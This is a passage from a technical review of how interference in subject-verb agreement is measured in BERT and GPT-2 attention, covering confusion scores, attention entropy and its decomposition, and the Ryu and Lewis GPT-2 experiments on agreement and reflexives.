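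### The confusion score

Lin, Tan and Frank (2019), in *Open Sesame*, had already tried to measure interference in BERT two years before the GPT-2 study. Their terms differ from those used here: they call the verb the "target" and the subject the "trigger". For each layer *l*, they add up the weights that the verb *Y* places on the words of a candidate noun phrase *x*<sub>i</sub>, and average over the layer's *A* heads:

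$$\text{attn}_l(x_i,Y) = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{a=1}^{A}\ \sum_{w \in x_i}\text{attn}_{la}(w,Y)$$

The confusion score is the negative logarithm of the subject's share, where *x*<sub>1</sub> is the subject phrase:

$$\text{conf}_l = -\log_2 \frac{\text{attn}_l(x_1,Y)}{\sum_{i}\text{attn}_l(x_i,Y)}$$

With one distractor, this is −log₂ of relative attention. It is computed on phrases, using attention averaged over heads. A score of 0 means the distractor gets no attention, 1 means an even split, and anything above 1 means the distractor gets more than the subject. Lin and colleagues generated 10,000 grammatical sentences for each of four conditions and averaged the scores over BERT's 12 layers. The last column below converts each mean score back into the subject's share, so these shares are geometric means.

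| Distractor | Example | Mean confusion | Subject's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a prepositional phrase, same number as subject | the cat near the dog does sleep | 0.97 | 51% |
| In a prepositional phrase, different number | the cat near the dogs does sleep | 0.93 | 52% |
| In a relative clause, same number | the cat that can comfort the dog does sleep | 0.85 | 55% |
| In a relative clause, different number | the cat that can comfort the dogs does sleep | 0.81 | 57% |

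A matching distractor raised confusion, as cue-based retrieval predicts, but only by 0.04. The effect was statistically significant, as expected with samples this large. The type of phrase containing the distractor had an effect three times as large. Lin and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that distractors in prepositional phrases give people more trouble than those in relative clauses. The effect of number may be understated, because the grammar that generated the sentences also allows "can", "will", "would" and "could" in place of "does", and these have the same form for singular and plural subjects.

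Confusion also fell with depth, by about 0.06 per layer. The fitted line runs from roughly 1.3 in the first layer, where the distractor phrase gets more attention than the subject, to 0.6 in the last.

Lin and colleagues concluded from scores close to 1 that BERT's attention is far from a perfect model of syntax. That is true of the average across a layer's heads, but a layer can contain a capable subject-verb head and still score almost as if it did not distinguish the two nouns. Suppose one head gives the subject .64 and the distractor .23, and the other eleven heads give each noun .10. The good head alone would have a confusion score of 0.44, while the layer's score would be 0.82. Ryu and Lewis avoided this dilution by selecting one head, though they then had to trust that selection.

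### Subjects, distractors and determiners that complicate the count

The formulas assume that each noun is a single token. When a tokenizer splits a word, Clark and colleagues add up the attention *to* its pieces and average the attention *from* them, so the attention from each word still sums to 1. The tokenizer split about 8% of the words in their data. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) instead uses the first piece to represent the whole word when extracting vectors.

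For attention in GPT-2, the first-piece rule would be a poor choice. If "posters" became "poster" and "s", the first piece would be the same as the singular noun, and the model would not yet have processed the plural ending at that position. Summing attention over the pieces is better, but it favors words with more pieces. A head that attends equally to all tokens gives a two-piece word twice the weight of a one-piece word. The cleanest solution is to choose nouns with the same number of tokens in both conditions.

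Multi-word subjects raise a similar problem. Timkey and Linzen found that their model often divided its attention between the two nouns of a compound, which in certain conditions made attraction look weaker than it was. They replaced the compounds with single nouns. Where that is impossible, attention to the subject and to the distractor has to be counted by the same rule. If each noun in a compound subject gets .20 and the distractor gets .40, relative attention is .50 for the whole compound but .33 for its last noun alone.

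Relative attention can handle two distractors if both are included in the denominator, but an even split is then 1/3, which gives a confusion score of log₂ 3, or about 1.58. This change in baseline affects Lin and colleagues' results for reflexive pronouns. "The lord could comfort the wizard by himself" had a mean confusion of 1.01, and adding a relative clause with another man in it, "the lord that can hurt the prince", raised the score to 1.57. Lin and colleagues take such increases as a sign that BERT attends to a noun it should ignore. BERT does attend to it, but attention split evenly among the nouns would have raised the score by 0.58, close to the 0.56 they found. Separate log-ratios for the subject against each distractor avoid the shifting baseline, because adding a noun doesn't change the existing ratios unless it changes the attention scores.

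Attention to determiners matters when they mark number, as English "this" and "these" do but "the" does not. The German determiners *die* and *den* in *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* mark case as well. A head could get the distractor's number from its determiner without attending to the noun. If the subject noun gets .30 of the attention, the distractor noun .10 and its determiner "these" .20, relative attention is .75 when only nouns count and .50 when "these" counts as part of the distractor.

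Summing attention over the whole phrase, as Lin and colleagues do, would catch this. In GPT-2, however, this inflates the total when the sentence opens with the subject, because "The" in "The slogan" attracts attention merely for being the first token. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* acknowledges that the heads that appear to attend to the subject may only be attending to the first token or to a proper noun. Starting every sentence with the same short phrase, such as "Yesterday", moves the subject out of first position and makes the phrase totals usable.

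## Attention entropy and its relation to attention to target

Attention to target uses only one of the weights that a head produces at the verb, while attention entropy uses all of them. It applies a formula that Claude Shannon published in 1948 in his theory of communication:

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j \log_2 a_j$$

Here *n* is the number of words and *a*<sub>j</sub> is the weight on word *j*. The term −log₂ *a*<sub>j</sub> has the same form as surprisal, so it is small for a heavily weighted word (0.51 bits at a weight of .70) and large for a lightly weighted one (4.32 bits at .05). Entropy is the average of these terms, with each word counting in proportion to its weight. Suppose a head at "were" gives the words "The slogan on the posters" weights of .10, .70, .05, .05 and .10. Then

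$$H = .70 \times 0.51 + 2 \times (.10 \times 3.32) + 2 \times (.05 \times 4.32) \approx 1.46 \text{ bits}$$

Entropy is 0 when one word has all the weight and reaches its maximum, log₂ *n*, when all words have equal weight. For five words the maximum is 2.32 bits. Raising 2 to the power *H* gives an effective number of attended words. A head with 1.46 bits spreads its attention as widely as a head that attends equally to 2.7 words. Some papers use natural logarithms, which would turn 1.46 bits into 1.01. Values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the base is the same.

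### Entropy in translation models

*What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (Ghader and Monz, 2017) measured attention entropy four years before Ryu and Lewis did. Its German-to-English system was a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, in which each English word attends to the words of the German sentence. Ghader and Monz compared this attention with word alignments that people had marked by hand in 508 sentence pairs. The alignments gave each English word a correct target, much as the subject is the correct target for a verb.

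For nouns, attention was concentrated, and its entropy correlated strongly with the mismatch between attention and the hand alignment. Ghader and Monz conclude that entropy can indicate how closely attention matches alignment for English nouns.

They draw no such conclusion for verbs. A verb corresponded to 1.2 German words on average, hardly more than the 1.1 for a noun, but only 49% of its attention went to those words, compared with 68% for nouns. Entropy was also higher for verbs, yet the system predicted them more accurately than nouns, and entropy correlated only weakly with prediction error. Much of the verbs' remaining attention went to adverbs, auxiliaries, subjects and objects, all of which can affect the choice of an English verb form.

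This is a good reason not to assume that high entropy at a verb means something has gone wrong. But it doesn't prove that spread-out attention helps with verbs, since nouns may be harder to translate for other reasons.

### The formula that Ryu and Lewis printed

Ryu and Lewis define attention entropy at word *i* as

$$\text{Entropy}(w_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \text{Attn}(w_i,w_j) \times \log_2 \text{Attn}(w_i,w_j)$$

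This differs from Shannon's formula in two ways. The more obvious one is the missing minus sign. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so the printed formula gives −1.46 for the example above, and more diffuse attention gets a lower value. In their text, low entropy means sharply focused attention, so the omission is almost certainly a misprint.

The same formula appears on the slides of a later talk, Ryu and Lewis (2022), *Using Transformer Language Models to Integrate Surprisal, Entropy, and Working Memory Retrieval*. The minus sign is also missing from the formulas in two papers that build on the measure, Oh and Schuler (2022), *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times*, and Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2025), *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval*. Programming the measure from these formulas without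 restoring the minus sign will reverse the direction of every effect.

The other difference is that the sum stops at the word before the verb. A GPT-2 head can also attend to the verb itself, so the weights on the earlier words usually add up to less than 1. Call their total *S*, and let *H*<sub>earlier</sub> be the entropy of these weights after rescaling them to sum to 1. With the minus sign restored, the formula gives

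$$S \times H_{\text{earlier}} - S \log_2 S$$

The result therefore depends on how much attention stays on the verb as well as how the rest is distributed. Suppose a head splits its attention mainly between the nouns, with weights of .10, .40, .05, .05 and .40 on the earlier words. The formula gives 1.82 bits if the verb gets no weight. If the verb gets .20 and the other weights shrink in proportion, the result is 1.72 bits, and if the verb gets .50, it is 1.41. This is lower than the 1.46 bits of the head that was fixed on the subject, even though the relative weights on the earlier words haven't changed. "Was" and "were" may receive different amounts of attention at their own positions, which could distort a comparison between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

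### Normalised attention entropy

Oh and Schuler make two corrections. They rescale the weights on earlier words to sum to 1, and they divide the entropy by its maximum for that number of words. With the minus sign added, their measure is

$$\text{NAE}_i = -\frac{1}{\log_2(i-1)}\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} b_j \log_2 b_j, \qquad b_j = \frac{\text{Attn}(w_i,w_j)}{\sum_{m=1}^{i-1}\text{Attn}(w_i,w_m)}$$

Normalised entropy runs from 0 to 1. It is 1.46/2.32 = .63 for the head fixed on the subject and .78 for the head that splits its attention between the nouns. These values don't depend on the weight each head places on the verb. The measure is undefined at the second word of a text, because there is only one earlier word and the divisor, log₂ 1, is 0.

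Oh and Schuler needed these corrections because they wanted to predict reading times in whole stories, and their regression models did not converge properly with the original measure. *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty* (Dotlačil and Takmaz, 2026) has the same aim but uses a quantity called energy, one of whose terms is attention entropy.

Dividing entropy by its maximum matters when inputs differ in length. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), for example, studies a transformer for tables of data. Its heads attend over 4 blocks of features in one dataset and 35 in another, so the largest possible entropy is about 2.6 times as high in the second.

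However, the division can also introduce a length effect. Suppose a head always divides its attention equally between two nouns and ignores everything else. Its entropy is 1 bit in any sentence, but its normalised entropy is .43 with five earlier words, .30 with ten and .10 with 1,024. The head seems more focused in longer texts even though it does the same thing in all of them. Every version of the slogan sentences has five words before the verb, so only the rescaling, not the division, can affect the results. *When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a study of how distractors affect Dutch language models, rescales the weights but does not divide by the maximum, which is sensible for sentences of equal length.

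### Whether to count the first token

The large weight that many heads put on the first token also affects entropy. Vig and Belinkov (2019) found in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* that the smallest GPT-2 put an average of 57% of its attention on this token, and some heads put more than 97% there. They excluded it and rescaled the other weights before calculating entropy.

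Leaving out the first token can change the entropy substantially. If a head gives .80 to the opening "The" and .05 to each of the other four words, its entropy is 1.12 bits, which suggests fairly concentrated attention. Without "The", the four remaining weights are equal and the entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four words. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports a similar increase for the language model LLaMA-8B, from 1.21 with the first token to 2.61 without it.

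The lower value describes the whole distribution, and the higher one describes how the head distributes its remaining attention, so neither is simply the correct one. When little attention remains, rescaling magnifies it greatly. If the first token has .97 of the attention, the rescaled weights are about 33 times their original size, so tiny differences can dominate the result. Vig and Belinkov therefore also excluded words that put over 90% of their attention on the first token. Leaving out the first token would also remove the subject in a sentence such as "She left".

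Researchers can restrict the count in other ways. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), which uses entropy to study the training of reasoning models, defines one version of entropy that includes only the *k* largest weights and another that includes only the first 256 positions. An entropy value is hard to interpret unless the paper states which words the calculation includes.

### Attention weights are not probabilities of retrieval

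Ryu and Lewis mention interpreting high entropy as uncertainty about which noun is the subject, but they warn that this is "not strictly warranted" because the head does not use its weights as probabilities to pick a target.

A head returns a blend of words rather than a single word, so entropy describes how evenly it mixes them. To conclude that the model is unsure about the subject, a researcher would also need evidence of how the model uses the blend. Oh and Schuler later omit this caveat when they describe attention entropy as a measure of interference due to uncertainty about the target.

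The distinction also matters for the comparison with human memory, where retrieval ends with one item. A head that gives the subject .70 and the distractor .10 in half of the sentences, and the reverse in the other half, has an average attention to target of .40. So does a head that gives each noun .40 in every sentence. But with the remaining weights as before, the first head's entropy averages 1.46 bits and the second's 1.82. Entropy can therefore help to distinguish a head that sometimes attends mostly to the wrong noun from one that always divides its attention between the two, which average attention to target cannot do.

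### The same entropy for the right noun and the wrong one

Entropy depends on the sizes of the weights but not on which words have them. Swapping the weights on the two nouns in the first example gives:

| | The | slogan | on | the | posters | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed on the subject | .10 | .70 | .05 | .05 | .10 | 1.46 |
| Fixed on the distractor | .10 | .10 | .05 | .05 | .70 | 1.46 |

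The two heads have identical entropies, although one attends mostly to the subject and the other mostly to the wrong noun. Attention to target easily distinguishes them, at .70 for the first and .10 for the second.

This is a problem for the idea that more interference means more entropy. As weight moves from "slogan" to "posters", entropy rises from 1.46 to 1.82 bits when the nouns have equal weight, then falls back to 1.46. If a distractor drew nearly all of the subject's attention, entropy might show no interference. The idea holds only while the subject keeps at least as much weight as the distractor.

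Oh and Schuler recognise a similar limitation in a measure they base on the change in entropy from one word to the next. This measure does not register a shift of attention between words if the overall spread stays the same. They also tested the sum of the absolute changes in the attention weights, which does register such shifts.

### How far attention to target determines entropy

Entropy can be written as a sum with attention to target in it. Let *t* be attention to target. The other words share the remaining 1 − *t*, so each of their weights is (1 − *t*)*q*<sub>j</sub>, where the *q*<sub>j</sub> sum to 1. Substituting these weights into the definition gives

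$$H = -t\log_2 t - \sum_j (1-t)q_j \log_2\big[(1-t)q_j\big]$$

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so this separates into

$$H = \underbrace{-t\log_2 t-(1-t)\log_2(1-t)}_{h(t)} + (1-t)\,\underbrace{\Big(-\sum_j q_j\log_2 q_j\Big)}_{H(\text{rest})}$$

or, more briefly, *H* = *h*(*t*) + (1 − *t*)·*H*(rest). The two-way entropy *h*(*t*) covers the division between the subject and everything else. It is 0 when *t* is 0 or 1 and reaches 1 bit when *t* is .50. *H*(rest) is the entropy among the other words alone, and it counts in proportion to the attention they receive.

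For a given *t*, entropy is lowest when a single other word takes all the remaining weight, which makes *H*(rest) zero. It is highest when the other words share that weight equally. With five words, the possible ranges are:

| Attention to target | Lowest entropy | Highest entropy |
|---|---|---|
| .10 | 0.47 | 2.27 |
| .40 | 0.97 | 2.17 |
| .70 | 0.88 | 1.48 |
| .90 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

The range of possible entropy for a given *t* is narrow when the subject has most of the attention and wide otherwise. The range also grows with sentence length. At *t* = .40, the highest possible entropy is 2.17 bits for a five-word sentence and 2.87 bits for a ten-word sentence.

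Entropy limits the values that attention to target can take. With five words and an entropy of 0.5 bits, the subject's weight must be either between .89 and .93 or no higher than .11. Low entropy means that the head's attention is concentrated on one word, which may or may not be the subject. At 1.46 bits, attention to target can be anything from 0 to about .71.

The two patterns from the previous section with an attention to target of .40 illustrate this. The head that splits its attention between the nouns has an entropy of 0.97 + .60 × 1.42 = 1.82 bits. The head that gives .15 to each of the four other words has an entropy of 0.97 + .60 × 2 = 2.17 bits. The second head has higher entropy but less competition from the distractor, which gets .15 of its attention, compared with .40 in the first head.

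A more extreme case in the table is *t* = .40, where the lowest possible entropy, 0.97 bits, occurs when one other word receives the remaining .60. If that word is "posters", the distractor receives more attention than the subject, and no other word receives any. Competition from the distractor is then as strong as it can be at that level of attention to target, yet entropy is at its minimum.

### When the two measures rise together

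It might seem that entropy must fall whenever attention to target rises. This is true when the subject already has a lot of weight, but not when it has little. If the other words keep their proportions, the change in entropy for a small increase in *t* is

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \log_2\frac{1-t}{t} - H(\text{rest})$$

If the other words keep their proportions, more attention to the subject lowers entropy only when that attention, *t*, is greater than 1/(1 + *m*), where *m* is the effective number of other words, 2 to the power *H*(rest). Since *m* is at least 1, this threshold is never higher than .50, so above .50 more attention to the subject always lowers entropy.

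Below the threshold, more attention to the target means higher entropy. In the pattern fixed on "posters", the words other than the subject have an effective number of 2.1, which puts the threshold at .32. Raising the subject's weight from .10 to .30 and shrinking the others in proportion increases entropy from 1.46 to 1.65 bits. The head now attends more to the correct word, but a researcher who equated entropy with interference would conclude that it was doing worse.

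Attention to target and entropy are particularly likely to rise together in heads with a strong preference for the first token. One example is the head that gives .80 to "The" and .05 to every other word. If it moves .15 from "The" to "slogan", attention to target rises from .05 to .20 and entropy from 1.12 to 1.52 bits. A negative relation between the two measures should therefore be checked for each head rather than assumed.

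### Finding the part that reflects competition

The 2022 slides by Ryu and Lewis present the usual assumption, that more diffuse attention means greater similarity-based interference, as an intuition. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* similarly interprets a rise in entropy with a plural distractor as greater competition in retrieval.

That study also describes its measure as the spread of attention over candidate nouns, but the measure must include other words too. Its baseline entropy for English is about 2.1, while even the longer English sentences, such as "The statue in the elf's garden", have only three nouns before the verb, and three nouns can produce at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. A change in entropy could therefore come from any of the other words. The inference would be stronger if the measure counted only nouns, though an equal split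 would still not show whether the distractor was gaining or losing attention.

Takmaz and colleagues are more careful, noting that diffuse attention does not necessarily mean confusion or interference, because a model may need to gather information from many words.

Applying the same decomposition to the two nouns isolates the relevant part. Let *c* be the combined weight on subject and distractor, and *r* the relative attention. Then

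$$H = h(c) + c\,h(r) + (1-c)\,H(\text{other words})$$

The middle term, *c* × *h*(*r*), which I will call the noun term, is the only one that depends on how the two nouns divide their weight. It is .80 × 1 = 0.80 bits in the split pattern and .55 × 0.85 = 0.46 bits in the pattern spread over the other words. The noun term is therefore higher for the pattern with more competition between the nouns, whereas total entropy is lower for that pattern. The noun term cannot exceed 1 bit, so any larger difference in entropy between two conditions must come partly from the other terms.

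The noun term is the same whichever noun receives more attention, because *h*(*r*) has the same value for .88 and .12, so it has to be read alongside relative attention. It adds no information beyond relative attention and the combined weight on the nouns, but it shows how much of an entropy difference competition between the nouns can explain.

Reporting attention to target together with entropy, as Ryu and Lewis do, helps a good deal, but both measures stay the same if the words other than the subject exchange weights. If the opening "The" got .40 and "posters" got .10 in the split pattern, instead of the other way round, attention to target would still be .40 and entropy would still be 1.82 bits, but the other .40 would go to a word that no reader would mistake for a subject. This is a realistic alternative to competition between nouns, because GPT-2 heads tend to put a lot of weight on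 the first token. Relative attention distinguishes the two cases, since it rises from .50 to .80 when the weights are exchanged.

| Pattern | Attention to target | Entropy (bits) | Relative attention | Noun term (bits) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the subject | .70 | 1.46 | .88 | 0.43 | The head finds the subject |
| On the distractor | .10 | 1.46 | .12 | 0.43 | The head attends to the wrong noun |
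| Split between the two nouns | .40 | 1.82 | .50 | 0.80 | The distractor competes with the subject |
| Split between the subject and the first word | .40 | 1.82 | .80 | 0.36 | The first word takes weight, with little competition from the distractor |
| Spread widely, with the subject ahead | .40 | 2.17 | .73 | 0.46 | Attention is diffuse, and the distractor gets no more than the other words |

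## The agreement experiment in GPT-2

Ryu and Lewis ran GPT-2 on sentences that people had already read in timed experiments. At each verb they recorded the verb's surprisal and two properties of head4_3, the head that had scored best in their search: its attention to target and its attention entropy. They used surprisal to predict reading times, and the attention measures to examine how the model relates the verb to the nouns before it. (*Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* describes their entropy as an aggregate over several heads, but the agreement results come from head4_3 alone.)

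### The model and the sentences

Ryu and Lewis call their model "medium-sized", but it has 12 layers and is the smallest of the four that *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes. Software libraries usually use "medium" for the next size up, which has 24 layers. If someone repeats the experiment with that model, its head4_3 will not be the head that Ryu and Lewis studied.

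The experiment uses three sets of sentences. Wagers and colleagues wrote the slogan sentences and a second set, in which the verb belongs to a relative clause and the distractor comes before the subject. The third set comes from a 2013 eye-tracking study by Brian Dillon and colleagues. Every item has the same four versions as the slogan example. Ryu and Lewis also analysed plural-subject versions of the relative-clause items.

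| Materials | Items | Interfering, ungrammatical version | Subject's distance from verb | Distractor's distance from verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wagers, prepositional phrase | 24 | The slogan on the posters were … | 4 words | 1 word |
| Dillon | 48 | The executive who oversaw the middle managers apparently were … | 7 words | 2 words |
| Wagers, relative clause | 48 | The commentators who the viewer trust … | 1 word | 4 words |
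| Wagers, relative clause, plural subject | same 48 | The commentator who the viewers trusts … | 1 word | 4 words |

A head that always attends to the previous word will attend to the subject in the relative-clause items, so the slogan and Dillon sentences better test whether head4_3 can find a subject.

### Surprisal at the verb

In ungrammatical sentences with a singular subject, a distractor that matched the verb in number made the verb less surprising. GPT-2 gave "were" a higher probability after "The slogan on the posters" than after "The slogan on the poster". The difference was about 3 bits in the slogan set, so the plural distractor made the wrong verb roughly eight times as probable. Ryu and Lewis state no other effect size in their text, but plot the rest as means with 95% confidence intervals. The effect was largest in the slogan set and smaller when the distractor came before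 the subject.

The distractor's number made essentially no difference to surprisal in grammatical sentences or in ungrammatical sentences with a plural subject and a singular verb. Wagers and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in people, who showed attraction only with singular subjects.

Von der Malsburg and Padó later ran the Wagers sentences through eleven models, including this GPT-2. They found a similar pattern for prepositional phrases with a singular subject. A matching distractor lowered the surprisal of an ungrammatical verb by 2.4 bits on average, while in grammatical sentences surprisal differed by only 0.11 bits (standard error 0.07) between matching and non-matching distractors.

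The result for plural subjects is less well supported. Across the eleven models, a matching distractor lowered the surprisal of an ungrammatical verb by about 0.4 bits in prepositional sentences with plural subjects. In relative clauses it lowered surprisal by about 0.9 bits, whether the subject was singular or plural. Ryu and Lewis report no statistical tests comparing the versions of each item, and such tests can detect small effects that are hard to see in a plot of means. It would be safer to say that GPT-2 shows a weaker effect with plural subjects, rather than no effect.

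### Could GPT-2 have learned the error from its training text?

People make errors like "The slogan on the posters were", so GPT-2 might simply have learned to expect them. To check, Ryu and Lewis took 241 sentences from a corpus of Reddit posts. In each sentence, the verb disagreed with its subject and another noun stood between the two.

| | Distractor matches verb | Distractor does not match |
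|---|---|---|
| Singular subject, plural verb | 80 | 39 |
| Plural subject, singular verb | 71 | 51 |

With singular subjects, matching distractors were about twice as common, a difference of 1 bit. The effect in the slogan sentences was 3 bits, which leaves 2 bits, or a factor of four, unexplained. Ryu and Lewis conclude that errors in the training text are unlikely to be the whole explanation, but they want a larger corpus study before ruling it out.

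Chance alone would not explain the gap. With counts of 80 and 39, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.4 to 3.0, and the upper end corresponds to 1.6 bits.

But the comparison has a more basic problem, which is that the sample contains only errors. The probability of "were" after "The slogan on the posters" depends on how often writers make the error in that context, compared with how often they write "was". The relevant quantity is therefore the *rate* of errors with each kind of distractor. If *N* is the number of all sentences of each kind, correct ones included, then

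$$\frac{\text{error rate with plural distractor}}{\text{error rate with singular distractor}} = \frac{80}{39} \times \frac{N_{\text{singular distractor}}}{N_{\text{plural distractor}}}$$

If singular subjects were followed by singular distractors four times as often as by plural ones, the ratio of error rates would be 8.2, or 3.0 bits, and the training text could account for the entire effect. Four to one may be too high, and Ryu and Lewis do not report the totals. But singular nouns outnumber plural ones in English, so the unexplained part is probably smaller than 2 bits.

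For plural subjects, the correction works in the opposite direction, because the matching distractor is the singular one. It would shrink or even reverse the ratio of 71 to 51, which fits the weaker surprisal effect with plural subjects and so makes the training-data explanation somewhat more plausible.

Reddit posts are also only a stand-in for GPT-2's training data. Radford and colleagues trained the model on about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to, not on the posts themselves. Those pages may contain fewer agreement errors, but the ratio is what matters here, and Wagers and colleagues note that attraction errors appear even in well-edited newspapers.

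Von der Malsburg and Padó still treat the question as open. If GPT-2 learned the pattern from writers' mistakes, its surprisal could resemble human reading times even if its attention does not resemble human memory retrieval.

### Attention at the verb

In all four sets of results, the interfering sentences had the highest attention entropy and the lowest attention to target in head4_3. This held in grammatical sentences too, where surprisal had not changed. The values again appear only in plots, and Ryu and Lewis do not state how much attention weight the subject lost or whether the loss differed between sets.

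The result in grammatical sentences rules out the explanation that plural nouns simply attract more attention than singular ones. If they did, the interfering noun "posters" would draw attention away from the subject "slogan" before either verb. Instead, the subject receives less attention with "posters" than with "poster" when the verb is "were", and more when the verb is "was".

GPT-2 computes the keys of both nouns before it receives the verb, so the keys can't depend on which verb follows. The reversal must therefore arise at the verb, most likely in the query. This is fairly good evidence that head4_3 is sensitive to whether a noun's number matches the verb's, as cue-based retrieval requires.

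The effects of a matching distractor, including those for reflexive pronouns, are as follows.

| Sentences | Surprisal | Attention to target | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb, grammatical | no difference | lower | higher |
| Subject-verb, ungrammatical, singular subject | lower | lower | higher |
| Subject-verb, ungrammatical, plural subject | no difference | lower | higher |
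| Reflexive pronoun, ungrammatical | lower | little or no difference | little or no difference |

Surprisal and attention change together in only one of the four rows.

### The failed extension to reflexive pronouns

Ryu and Lewis repeated the experiment with reflexive pronouns, using sentences from Dillon and colleagues such as "The basketball coach who trained the star players usually blamed themselves for the …". Here the target is "coach", the distractor is "players", and the measurements come from the pronoun instead of the verb.

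Psycholinguists disagree about whether distractors affect how people read these sentences. Some argue that readers never consider "players" because a rule of grammar requires "themselves" to refer to a noun within its own clause. Dillon and colleagues tested 40 readers and found a speed-up of 119 ms for subject-verb agreement but no reliable speed-up for reflexives. Jäger and colleagues objected that the study was too small, and that a significant effect in one case but not the other does not establish a difference between them. In a larger study, they found similar speed-ups for both.

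GPT-2's surprisal results agree with the larger study. Surprisal at "themselves" was lower when the distractor was plural. But in head1_5, the best head for reflexives, Ryu and Lewis found little or no difference between interfering and non-interfering sentences in either attention entropy or attention to target.

They leave three explanations open:

- Another head may link reflexives with their nouns better than head1_5, and the selection method failed to find it.
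- GPT-2 may not reliably work out what the pronoun refers to.
- GPT-2 may do so with many heads at once, so that no single head shows the effect.

The selection method is a plausible cause. In the text that Ryu and Lewis used to choose the head, the noun was most often two words before the pronoun, as in "She blamed herself". In the test sentence, "coach" is eight words before "themselves". A head could easily do well on the short cases and fail on the long ones. High attention to "coach" in the non-interfering sentences would count against this explanation.

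It would also be easy to run both measures on the reflexive sentences in Head4_3, and then in every other head, a check that Ryu and Lewis do not report. Head4_3 was also on their list of reflexive heads and had already shown interference at verbs. The check would help to distinguish a poor choice of head from a process spread over many heads. It would not show whether GPT-2 resolves the pronoun correctly, which requires a test of the model's output.

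In any case, a null result in one head is no evidence that the model is free of interference, since its surprisal changed.

### Does interference affect reading only through surprisal?

The grammatical sentences are a puzzle for Ryu and Lewis. If diffuse attention means interference, and interference slows readers down, people should read "was" more slowly after "poster" than after "posters". But GPT-2's surprisal predicts no difference, and the evidence that people slow down is weak.

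They resolve it with an idea from Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*. Levy assumes that readers keep track of every possible structure *T* for the sentence and give each one a probability. After *k* words this probability is *P*<sub>k</sub>(*T*). The next word, *w*, eliminates all structures that are incompatible with it, and the probabilities of the remaining ones increase by the same factor so that they again sum to 1:

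$$\frac{P_{k+1}(T)}{P_k(T)} = \frac{1}{P(w \mid \text{context})}$$

Levy takes the difficulty of a word to be the size of this update, measured by relative entropy. Relative entropy is the average logarithm of the ratio above, weighted by the new probabilities. Because the ratio is the same for every surviving structure, the average is simple:

$$\sum_T P_{k+1}(T)\log_2\frac{P_{k+1}(T)}{P_k(T)} = -\log_2 P(w \mid \text{context})$$

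The right-hand side is the word's surprisal. If a word had a probability of 1/8, each surviving structure becomes eight times as probable and the update is 3 bits, no matter how many structures survive or what they look like. Levy therefore calls surprisal a "causal bottleneck", meaning that a reader's mental representations can affect difficulty only by changing word probabilities. Two models with identical word probabilities must then predict identical reading times.

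Ryu and Lewis apply this to interference. A similar distractor changes the model's representations, and head4_3's attention reflects the change. The change affects the verb's probability only in ungrammatical sentences, so reading times should differ there but not in grammatical sentences, even though attention differs in both.

This is coherent and appealing. In a standard probabilistic grammar, the number of "posters" does not affect whether "was" or "were" comes next, so surprisal from such a grammar predicts no interference. GPT-2 learns probabilities that do depend on the distractor, so one theory can cover effects that researchers had usually attributed to memory.

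However, the dissociation in grammatical sentences is a fact about GPT-2 alone, so it is not by itself evidence for a bottleneck. The test is whether people read two versions of a sentence equally fast when GPT-2's surprisal is the same for both but its attention differs.

The slogan sentences are poorly suited to detecting interference in grammatical sentences, because plural nouns take longer to read for reasons unrelated to agreement. In one experiment by Wagers and colleagues, a plural distractor slowed reading by 24 ms at the noun and 17 ms at the following word. In grammatical sentences, the plural distractor is the one that does *not* interfere, so this slowdown could hide one caused by interference.

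The relative-clause sentences are better because the distractor is further from the verb. On the word after a grammatical verb with a singular subject, a matching distractor made people 6 ms slower in one experiment and 8 ms faster in another. Neither difference was significant, which is what the bottleneck predicts, but the measurements are too imprecise to rule out the 9 ms slow-down that Nicenboim and colleagues estimated for German.

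In sentences with plural subjects, Ryu and Lewis found that a matching distractor changed attention but not surprisal. Readers in Wagers and colleagues' experiment also showed no attraction in these sentences, so people seem to follow surprisal rather than attention. However, von der Malsburg and Padó found that surprisal does fall in these sentences, so this comparison is not useful support for the bottleneck.

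They also found an effect in *grammatical* relative clauses with plural subjects. The verb in "The marines who the officers want to promote" had 0.93 bits more surprisal than the verb in "The marine who the officers want to promote". Von der Malsburg and Padó regard this as impossible to explain, since theories of attraction predict trouble from the noun that differs from the subject. The effect is less strange in terms of interference, because "marines" matches the verb and cue overload predicts a slow-down. But Wagers and colleagues' readers showed no reliable difference between such sentences. So surprisal can differ between grammatical sentences without a corresponding difference in reading times.

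Evidence from other constructions also challenges the bottleneck. Garden-path sentences, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", lead readers to an analysis that they then have to revise. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) notes that surprisal predicts too little difficulty for these sentences. It attributes this to the bottleneck itself, because surprisal combines updates to all kinds of beliefs, while the difficulty may come specifically from updates to beliefs about syntax. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) argues that a language model's surprisal can explain these effects after all. If so, the problem may be the probabilities that particular models assign, not Levy's theory. That would defend the bottleneck, but not the assumption that GPT-2's surprisal is close enough to a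 human reader's to test it.

Ryu and Lewis later reported that attention entropy predicts reading times independently of surprisal. This result is hard to reconcile with a strict bottleneck unless GPT-2's surprisal is a flawed estimate of the reader's.

Head4_3's attention at the verb comes too late to affect the verb's own surprisal, but it could affect the surprisal of the next word, such as "designed". Wagers and colleagues found their clearest attraction effects on the word after the verb, so surprisal at that word would be worth measuring too.

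## Other heads, models and languages

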